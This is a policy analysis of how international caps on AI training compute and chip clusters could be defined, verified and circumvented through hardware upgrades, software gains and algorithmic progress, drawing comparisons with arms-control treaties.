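Developers can also upgrade a finished AI model by training it further. The MIRI drafters estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft does not try to ban their use, but it bans any later training run of more than 10^23 FLOP on an old model.

The clauses on training do not count the combined compute of successive runs on the same model. A developer could propose ten runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each, for a total of almost 10^24. Each run would need the inspectors' approval, so they could refuse, but they would have to rely on their own judgment because no run would reach the numerical limit. SALT II avoided this problem for silos by measuring every enlargement from a fixed date.

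The European Union uses a percentage instead. Its AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model duties such as documenting how the model was trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as usually summarised, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

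A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for the most powerful models, which the law presumes to carry "systemic risk", and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP respectively. The guideline determines who is responsible, much as SALT II's 5 percent test determined whether a missile was a new type. But the guideline sets no cap, and a new AI model is not illegal, whereas a new type of missile could be.

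The Diffusion Rule set a similar percentage limit. It barred approved companies from training the most advanced controlled models outside the allied countries without permission, but let them fine-tune an existing model there using up to 25% of the operations in its original training. The rule's controls applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

| Original training run | EU: new provider above | Diffusion Rule: fine-tuning allowed up to | MIRI draft: banned above |
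|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | 10^23 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

The first row is about the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A percentage limit allows larger modifications to larger models. A quarter of 10^26 FLOP, for example, is two and a half times the threshold above which EU law presumes that an entire model carries systemic risk. The MIRI limit is the same for every old model, so it is much stricter for the largest ones. This suits the drafters' aim of stopping powerful models from improving, whereas the Commission mainly wants to know whom to hold responsible.

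### Changing the thresholds

Both draft treaties let the parties revise the numerical limits. Under the Washington treaty, the parties were not due to consider changes for eight years. Miotti's draft provides for a conference at least once a year. It calls its thresholds imperfect and acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation as methods improve.

The MIRI draft would allow faster changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a monitored cluster or the limits on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. Either country could therefore undo a stricter limit within a month.

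Such a change could also affect owners who had not bought or upgraded any chips. The drafters suggest that the monitoring threshold might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. A company that already had ten H100s would then have to hand them over to a monitored facility. The ABM Treaty avoided a similar problem for the United States by exempting its existing warning radars.

The Diffusion Rule's threshold for models could instead rise. According to AGORA, the rule did not control a model if it took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best openly published one. As companies published more capable models, the controls would apply only to larger training runs. BIS could let the threshold rise because there was little point in restricting exports of something anyone could download.

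## Hardware upgrades to an installed AI cluster

An AI data centre contains servers, each usually holding eight accelerators. Its owner can make it more capable by changing the accelerators, their memory, the network between the servers, or the power and cooling. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would count only some of these changes.

### What an owner can change

Replacing the accelerators usually brings the largest gain. An early example is Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By the usual accounts, engineers built it in 2011 and 2012 inside the 200 cabinets of its predecessor, Jaguar, by installing new processors and adding 18,688 Nvidia accelerators. Titan had nearly 12 times Jaguar's peak speed but used only about 17% more power.

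Vendors of AI servers now advertise hardware swaps for installed systems. Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments* describes a board with eight B100 chips as a "drop-in compatible upgrade" for data centres that already hold H100-type systems. The B100 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and is about 77% faster according to the listed speeds.

So far, owners of the largest clusters seem to have added new chips more often than they have replaced old ones. In June 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the American think tank IFP. The report also found that recent generations of chips had stayed in use for training leading models for about four years. A cap would make replacement more common, because an owner at the cap could no longer add chips. The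 Washington treaty made battleship refits more common in the same way when it stopped new building.

Workshops in China add memory to gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory on one side of its circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how factories double this to 48 with a kit that puts memory on both sides. TweakTown reports a similar change to the RTX 4080, which doubles the memory but not the rate at which data moves in and out of it. The extra memory helps mainly with inference (running a finished AI model). At least one Chinese cloud company, AutoDL, rents out modified cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads*.

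An H100 owner can't easily upgrade the chip's memory, because the memory sits in stacks beside the processor, inside the same sealed package. IFP explains that the H100 and H200 use the same processor, with five memory stacks on the H100 and six newer ones on the H200. An owner who wants the extra memory therefore has to buy new chips.

New switches, cables and network adapters let existing chips exchange results faster, so the chips are idle less often. Better power and cooling can also speed up a cluster. Nvidia lists the H100's maximum power as "configurable", up to 700 watts. If a building cannot provide enough power or cooling to run its chips at full power, the owner can run them at a lower setting and raise it after installing new transformers or chillers. The manufacturer's peak speed already assumes full power, so the upgrade would not change a count based on that figure.

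### Ten thousand H100s under a cap

A hypothetical company is at its cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents, with 10,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation. It could replace the H100s with H200s or Blackwell B200s. Or it could keep the H100s and install a faster network that raises utilisation to 45%.

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the usual 989, because its figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. An official who copied that number would count the company's cluster as 20,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia lists the same peak speed for the H200. It publishes a total of 36,000 trillion for eight B200s. Halving that to remove the gain from skipped zeros, then dividing by eight, gives 2,250 trillion per chip. The B200 memory figures below are Nvidia's totals for an eight-chip server divided by eight.

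| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 |

The next table shows how each change would count under four rules. The rule in the fourth column uses peak speed or memory, whichever gives the higher total, with 80 gigabytes counting as one H100-equivalent. Delivered operations are peak speed multiplied by utilisation. The table gives them as a number of H100s running at 35% utilisation, on the assumption that the H200s and B200s would also run at 35%.

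| Cluster | Number of chips | Peak operations | Peak operations or memory | Delivered operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 17,625 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 B200s | 10,000 | 22,750 | 22,750 | 22,750 |
| 10,000 H100s with a faster network | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,857 |

A limit on the number of chips would allow all three changes and push owners towards the most powerful chips. Without such a limit, a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, and IFP estimates that the H200 gives 70% as much training performance per dollar as the B300, the top Blackwell chip. Under the limit, the buyer would care mainly about the speed of each chip, and the B300 has more than twice the peak speed of the H200.

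Whether the H200s should count as 10,000 or 17,625 depends on what the cap is for. According to IFP, processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* finds the extra memory most useful for serving models that handle long texts. In Nvidia's own tests, the H200 ran two language models 1.6 and 1.9 times as fast as the H100, partly because its larger memory let it handle more requests at once. The memory rule counts each H200 as 1.76 H100s, which is therefore about right for inference but probably too high for training.

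Delivered operations would be the fairest measure if everyone agreed on which workload the chips should run. The count of 10,000 in the table would become 19,000 if the company ran the more favourable of Nvidia's two inference tests on its H200s. Nvidia also projects that a B200 server will train models three times as fast as an H100 server, which would raise the B200 cluster's count to about 30,000. Owners would have a reason to make their chips perform badly in any official test, as Iran would have had with its centrifuges when inspectors measured them.

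The network upgrade is equivalent to adding 2,857 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the extra chips would have cost about $89 million. But a gain from 35% to 45% is large for a network upgrade alone. It shortens each job by 22%, and all of that time must have been spent waiting for the network. If the new network were twice as fast and halved the waiting, the chips must have been waiting 44% of the time before the upgrade. A well-designed cluster would probably gain less.

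### Sixteen H100s and a memory test

Small clusters would face a similar problem under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either speed or memory. A cluster of 16 H100s is exactly at both limits, so it would not need monitoring. If the owner replaced them with 16 H200s, the cluster's speed would not change, but its memory would rise from 1,280 gigabytes to 2,256, or 28.2 H100-equivalents. The owner would then have to move the chips to a monitored facility or keep only nine and lose 44% of the cluster's peak speed.

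This seems harsh on an owner who only wants to run a larger model. The 16 H200s would bring the owner no closer to completing a prohibited training run, since their peak speed is the same. The memory test is aimed at training runs spread over many small clusters. Each cluster typically has to hold a copy of the model, so more memory allows a larger model. The test makes sense for that purpose, but it also covers many clusters whose owners have no such plan.

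The memory test would also apply to modified gaming cards, since the draft covers hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it. An RTX 4090 is usually rated at about a third of an H100, so 40 of them would count as about 13 H100-equivalents by speed. The modification doubles their total memory from 960 gigabytes to 1,920, the same as 24 H100s, which would put the owner over the limit without buying any accelerators.

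An upgrade to B200s can trigger monitoring under the speed limit alone. A standard server with eight B200s counts as 18.2 H100-equivalents, so a company that replaced its two H100 servers with one B200 server would come under monitoring.

### The case for counting every faster replacement

If faster replacements did not count as new capacity, the effective cap would rise each time owners upgraded their hardware. The company's 10,000 places would hold 10,000 H100-equivalents with H100s and 22,750 with B200s. With Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, they would hold about 40,400, based on Nvidia's preliminary figure of 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip.

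Even that may be too low, because Rubin is much faster on shorter numbers, with 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, each Rubin would count as 8.8 H100s instead of 4.0. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent both ways. The two definitions agree for the H100, H200 and B200, so the drafters had little reason to choose between them, but at the next refresh, using total processing performance would more than double the count.

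IFP says that Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every two or three years and now does so about once a year. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep the much larger missiles it had already put in old silos, but it came about seven years after SALT I. AI chips could go through several generations in that time.

A cap on peak operations would count faster chips automatically, so the argument would be about exemptions. Repair has the strongest case for one. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, and about a dozen small firms there now repair them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm repairs up to 500 chips a month. Industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance.

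At that rate, between 2,000 and 5,000 of the company's chips would need repair each year, or 20% to 50% of the cluster. Iran replaced only about 4% of its centrifuges a year. Many of the chips in China had been running around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support, so the company's chips might need fewer repairs. But a cap that made each repair slow or difficult would still gradually shrink the cluster.

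Energy saving is a weaker reason for an exemption. A server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, according to Nvidia, while one with eight H100s is usually rated at 10.2. If the company replaced all 10,000 chips one for one, its servers' maximum draw would rise from 12.8 megawatts (MW) to 17.9. It could instead install 4,395 B200s, which would match the old cluster's peak speed and draw about 7.9 MW. That would cut power use by 38% without exceeding the cap, so the company would not need an exemption.

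Manufacturers also stop making old chips, so owners can no longer buy identical spares. If a fifth of the working H100s failed every year and nobody repaired or replaced them, about 41% would still be working after four years. Repairs could slow this loss considerably. BNN Bloomberg reports that the Chinese firms also fix A100s, the generation before the H100, and that one firm charges about 10% of a chip's original price. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", which seems inconsistent with the demand for repairs.

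Owners of discontinued chips would not need an exemption from the count either. They could replace old chips with fewer new ones, for example 91 failed H100s with 40 B200s, and stay at the same total. But they would need permission to mix models, and a rule requiring them to replace each chip with the same model would forbid that.

### Rules for swapping chips

A rule that lets owners freely replace a chip with another of the same type is easy to check, and it worked for Iran's centrifuges. But a chip's name doesn't reliably identify its type. Nvidia sells two versions of the H100, the SXM and the NVL, and the NVL has 94 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 but is about 16% slower. If the company replaced its SXM chips with NVL ones, it would still have 10,000 H100s, but they would be equivalent to 8,440 SXM chips by speed or 11,750 by memory. The rule would need to specify speed, memory and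 connections as well as the name.

A percentage margin would avoid arguments over small differences like these. It would have to apply to every specification that matters, because manufacturers can improve one without improving the others. The B300, for instance, has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the B200, but has 50% more memory and is 50% faster on 4-bit numbers. If the margin covered only 16-bit speed, B300s could replace B200s without counting as an upgrade.

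The margin would also need a fixed starting point, as silo enlargements had under SALT II. If each replacement could be 5% faster than the chip it replaced, five successive replacements could increase speed by 28%. A compute cap could prevent this by comparing every replacement with the first chip registered in that place.

Under a credit rule, the company would get back one H100-equivalent for each H100 it destroyed in front of inspectors. It could then renew the cluster in batches, destroying 91 H100s for every 40 B200s it installed, without ever exceeding the cap. But the old chips are still valuable. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $312 million new, so even at half price the company would be destroying more than $150 million of equipment. It might reasonably ask for the same credit if it sold the chips to another monitored facility that had room under its own cap.

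The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips, and lets inspectors watch. This is no burden for a planned refresh, which takes months to order and install, but it would be awkward for repairs. If 2,000 to 5,000 chips failed each year and every spare took two weeks to arrive, 77 to 192 chips would be out of service at any time, up to about 2% of the cluster. The company could store spares on site, but they would count towards the cap. A small margin on the total would be a simpler solution, since a 5% allowance would cover 500 H100s.

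### Where the old chips go

A replaced chip usually still works. If the company lawfully replaced its 10,000 H100s with 4,395 B200s and secretly kept the H100s, it would have twice the permitted capacity. The disposal of old chips therefore matters at least as much as the installation of new ones.

Hiding the old chips would not be very hard if the owner split them up. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. The old cluster would fill ten of the 1,000-chip sites or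 100 of the containers.

The draft counts removed chips, even broken ones, until inspectors certify their destruction. One reason for this rule is that a broken card can contain a working processor. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers moving the processors and memory from gaming cards to new boards for AI work. If owners could throw away "broken" cards without supervision, workshops could salvage the parts.

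The rule depends on inspectors working quickly. If they certified destruction once a month, between 170 and 420 failed chips would be waiting by the end of each month, and the company would have to run up to 4% fewer working chips to stay under the cap. Warranties also complicate the rule. Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip within three years of sale, according to BNN Bloomberg. If the manufacturer repairs the returned chip instead of destroying it, someone has to keep counting it at the manufacturer's site.

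### What inspectors could detect

The table shows what each source of evidence available to inspectors would reveal if the company secretly made one of the three changes to a declared cluster.

| Change | Count of chips | Serial numbers | Supply records | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s to H200s | No difference | New numbers | Delivery of 10,000 H200s | Same maximum |
| H100s to B200s | No difference | New numbers | Delivery of 10,000 B200s | Maximum up about 40% |
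| Faster network | No difference | No difference | Delivery of switches and cables | Probably slightly higher |

Counting chips is the simplest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The cameras would probably be more useful than the count for detecting upgrades, because replacing 10,000 chips takes a lot of visible work.

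Inspectors could detect a swap by comparing serial numbers with the register that the draft treaty requires. But a number printed on a board is weak evidence, because a workshop can put a different processor on that board. An electronic identity inside the chip would be harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that use a secret key to prove where they are, but warn that anyone who extracted the key could give a false location. An extracted key could also be used to make a new chip pass for an old one.

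Supply records are promising because few companies make the important parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory stacks that AI chips use. The 10,000 H200s would need 60,000 of them, which would be hard to leave out of both the memory manufacturer's records and Nvidia's. Records would help less with the modified RTX 4090s, because gaming cards use ordinary memory chips that more buyers want.

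The records are also incomplete for chips that manufacturers have already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The company in the example would need only 1% of that million. The Chinese trade in repairing H100s shows that such chips do reach buyers, since the United States banned sales of the H100 to China in 2022, before Nvidia launched it.

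Power draw is the least reliable of these signs. Nvidia advertises the H200 as having the same power profile as the H100, so a meter would not reveal that swap. The company could also easily disguise an upgrade to B200s by installing fewer chips. It could run 7,128 B200s within the 12.8 MW that its old servers could draw, and they would have the peak speed of about 16,200 H100s. Its electricity use would stay the same and its chip count would fall by 29%, but its capacity would rise by 62%.

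An undetected swap would also undermine other checks. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the owner lists everything its chips did, and inspectors confirm that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. If the owner declared enough work to keep 9,500 of its 10,000 H100s busy, only 500 would be left over. But if the chips were really B200s, the declared work would use only 42% of their capacity, leaving the equivalent of 13,250 H100s free. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the chip model before they could rely on the list. They could choose servers at random and time a standard test on them, but an owner could slow a B200 down to an H100's speed during the test, so inspectors would also need to open some of the servers.

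The faster network is hard to detect for different reasons. Switches and cables have many uses, and the chips stay where they are. The draft treaty's register would show the new connections, but perhaps not for 90 days, and the two-week notice covers only chips. An inspector who knew the network's speed would still have to estimate how much it raised utilisation.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network directly. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves while restricting the data going in or out. The chips could still answer text queries, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then only need to check the speed of the connections leaving each group, and a faster network between groups would be a violation regardless of its effect on utilisation.

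## Software gains on unchanged accelerators

The owner of a cluster can also make it more capable without changing the hardware. These gains, often grouped together as software progress, work in three ways. Unlocking turns on disabled capacity in the chip, for example by removing a speed limit from its firmware (the built-in software that controls a device). Better execution lets the chip complete more operations per second, through improved code, better scheduling or numbers stored in fewer bits. Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations.

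A company with 10,000 H100s would still have 10,000 H100s after any of these changes, but the gains differ greatly in size, in how long they can continue, and in what inspectors could do about them.

### Unlocking a chip

In early 2021 Nvidia began selling the RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to stop miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. It reportedly said that a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit. It put a similar limit on later cards, but outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed in 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022.

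The lock on the later cards therefore held for about a year against people who wanted to earn some money from mining. A government that wanted to train a prohibited AI model could spend far more on breaking it. But Nvidia's task was hard, because the lock had to detect mining programs and leave games alone. A lock that slowed every program equally might be simpler to secure.

Nvidia's own mistake is probably the more serious warning. A manufacturer that can update a chip's firmware can also unlock the chip, so anyone relying on the lock has to trust both the manufacturer and the government with power over that manufacturer. China would have little reason to trust a lock on American clusters that an American company could remove.

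Software can't restore everything that a manufacturer has disabled. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, but Nvidia sells the usual version with 132 enabled because few chips leave the factory without defects. Even if an owner could restore the other 12, the chip would gain only about 9%.

The safest rule for a cap is to count a locked chip at its unlocked speed. Suppose inspectors slowed 10,000 H100s to half speed and counted them as 5,000. Anyone who defeated the lock could quickly double the cluster's capacity. If the chips still counted as 10,000, defeating the lock would not take the owner over the cap. Russia wanted to apply much the same rule to the American launchers in Romania, judging them by what the hardware could do with different software.

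This safety puts the owner at a disadvantage. A company would get no credit for agreeing to run its chips at half speed, so it would have no reason to agree. Inspectors could reasonably give credit for capacity that someone had destroyed, for instance by cutting a connection inside the chip, but the owner could not get that capacity back when the rules changed.

### More operations from the same chip

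MLPerf is a set of standard industry tests in which companies time how long their machines take to train or run the same AI models. Companies repeat the tests in regular rounds, and when the chip stays the same between rounds, most of the improvement comes from software. Nvidia reports that 512 H100s were 27% faster at training a model the size of GPT-3 in June 2024 than a year earlier. Within six months, new software also nearly tripled the speed at which Nvidia's H100-generation chips ran one small language model.

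The second result is much larger, probably because Nvidia's software for running language models was still new. Companies tune their machines heavily for these tests, so an ordinary owner might gain less, but can usually download the improved software for free.

Software gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed. A cluster running at 35% utilisation could become at most 2.9 times as fast, and the gain in practice would be much smaller.

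Software can raise an accelerator's peak speed by using shorter numbers. The H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but for years developers trained mainly with 16-bit numbers because rounding errors at 8 bits could spoil the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training its V3 model, released in December 2024, and kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision.

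In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) using mostly 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained using 8-bit numbers. That December Nvidia said it was using 4-bit training for the larger Nemotron 3 models, which were due in 2026.

An owner can use a number format only if the chip has circuits for it. The H100 has none for 4-bit arithmetic, so its owner can double peak performance only once, by going from 16 bits to 8. The B200 does have 4-bit circuits, so its owner can double it again by going from 8 bits to 4. The table shows the effect of changing formats on the 10,000 H100s, with the same utilisation figures as in the network example. The last column compares each result with the original cluster.

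| Number format | Utilisation | Delivered operations per chip (trillion per second) | Equivalent number of original chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 346 | 10,000 |
| 16-bit | 45% | 445 | 12,900 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 693 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit | 45% | 891 | 25,700 |

By this measure, the company could gain more from software than from replacing every chip with a B200, which would give it the equivalent of 22,750. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from software, because an operation on 8-bit numbers is slightly less useful than one on 16-bit numbers, and a company that already trains in 8 bits has already made this gain.

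The change of format would not alter the cluster's total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules. Under a cap on training operations, the largest permitted run would take less time but could not use more operations, provided that the cap counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, as the MIRI draft does.

AI models can now do some of the work of tuning code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small language model. In its June 2026 figures, as usually quoted, the average speedup rose from about 3 times for a model from May 2025 to about 52 times for one from April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

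A similar gain on a cluster of H100s is unlikely. The test program runs on a CPU instead of an accelerator, and it starts out very inefficient, whereas large developers have already tuned their code. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself. But if models can tune code cheaply, small owners may soon reach the utilisation that only companies with expert engineers reach today.

### More capability from each operation

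Gains from better algorithms have no obvious ceiling. Researchers measure them by how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

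That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study, so its range very probably comes from the same result.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates, with halving times between six and eight months. One is only a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold gain a year. Another is based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

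In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, doubled the central estimate to about 6 times a year. They began by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training computation F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more computation, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained by the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of such gains, a developer could reach the same score with about one-sixth of the computation, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

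The weak point is k, because it comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The second family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain. The third gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. After also allowing for statistical error in each family, they estimate that the yearly gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 50.

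The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft. For a series of capability levels, Scher identified the models that had set a new record for reaching each level with the least computation, then measured how quickly the record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

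The results for single levels ranged from 2 times a year to almost 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models can distort them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the December 2025 paper, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models. Scher recalculated without them and got 16 and 44 times, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still considered the method unreliable, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

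### Why the estimates differ

The researchers were partly measuring different things. Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing model with less computation. Catch-up is easier than advancing the frontier because later developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of the computation, not counting the computation that went into the earlier model. The December 2025 paper excluded distilled models where possible, which is one reason its estimate is lower.

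The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it misses the later gains from teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the computation to get the same score on some science and mathematics tests. Developers may also have trained recent models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

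All the estimates rely on models that companies happened to train, not on controlled experiments. If the companies with the best methods also use the most computation, the estimates may attribute some of the gains from better methods to computation. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that such biases could make the true rate much faster or slower. In the Epoch AI essay, a researcher who worked on the 2024 estimate calls this a potentially "devastating rebuttal" and now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

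Under a compute cap, the catch-up rate determines how soon developers could reproduce an existing dangerous model within the limit. They could learn from the dozens of models that had already exceeded the MIRI draft's ceiling by mid-2025. Distillation would help them much less in surpassing the best existing model, so the lower rates, from 3 to 6 times a year, are a better guide to how quickly developers could reach new capabilities under a cap.

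### How fast a fixed cap loses force

If developers need g times less computation each year to train the same model, a run at the cap after t years is equivalent to a run g^t times as large with the original methods. The table applies this to the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. It shows the size of the equivalent run and how far the cap would have to fall to keep its original effect.

| Years | Worth of a 10^24 run at 3× a year | Worth at 6× a year | Ceiling needed at 3× | Ceiling needed at 6× |
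|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by half in under eight months and by nine-tenths in about two years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, those reductions take less than five months and 15 months. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers could match those models within the cap after 5.7 years at the lower rate, 3.5 years at the higher rate, or just over two years at Scher's median of 16 times a year.

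The cap would still slow progress considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the combined growth is fifteenfold, and the cap would cut this to threefold. Developers would then need more than six years to make the progress that would otherwise take two and a half.

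Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability score of the leading models, which has been rising by about 0.55 a year, would still rise by about 0.3 a year if training computation stayed fixed. A perfectly enforced cap on training computation would therefore remove a little less than half of the yearly improvement. They also found that capability scores predict fairly well how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it. By their formula, a rise of 0.3 a year would still triple that length annually.

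The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies equally to small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute the second assumption. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even with estimates for untested methods, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, while the 2024 paper implied a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

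Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in two changes that matter more as training runs grow. The main one was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which almost all current language models use. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

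If that pattern continues, a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer get the larger efficiency gains that come with larger runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the historical gain is only about 9% a year once the part that depends on scale is removed. At that rate, the effective compute available under a fixed cap would take eight years to double.

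This is probably too optimistic. The experiments used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from these to runs 100,000 times larger. They also didn't test improvements in training data, or the training that developers do after the main run. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A limit on the size of training runs would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

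The calculation also assumes that research continues at the same pace under a cap. A cap on training runs would leave companies free to do many smaller experiments, but a cap on installed chips would limit those too. The calculation further assumes that new methods spread to everyone. If companies kept them secret, the cap would weaken sooner for some companies than for others.

### Should software gains count?

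The main argument for counting software gains as new capacity is that a cap exists to limit what AI systems can do. If the company's 10,000 H100s come to do the work of 25,700, a rival has as much reason to worry as if the company had bought another 15,700. Ignoring software gains would also affect what companies spend on. Under a cap on peak speed, replacing the chips with B200s would put the company far over its limit, but it could hire engineers to get a similar gain from code without using any of its allowance.

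The practical arguments against counting software gains are strong. New chips arrive in trucks and have serial numbers, whereas new code is a file that an owner can copy to every server at almost no cost, with no change outside the building. Software for the American warning radars posed the same difficulty. A count of delivered operations would also penalise owners who had done nothing wrong. If Nvidia released software that made every H100 27% faster, every owner at the cap would exceed it after a routine update and would have to switch off 21% of its chips.

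To work out utilisation, inspectors would also need to know what each job was and how many operations it needed, and companies regard their training code as a trade secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they say that this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and they call that "a tall order". They also think jobs would be hard to identify from outside signs such as power use.

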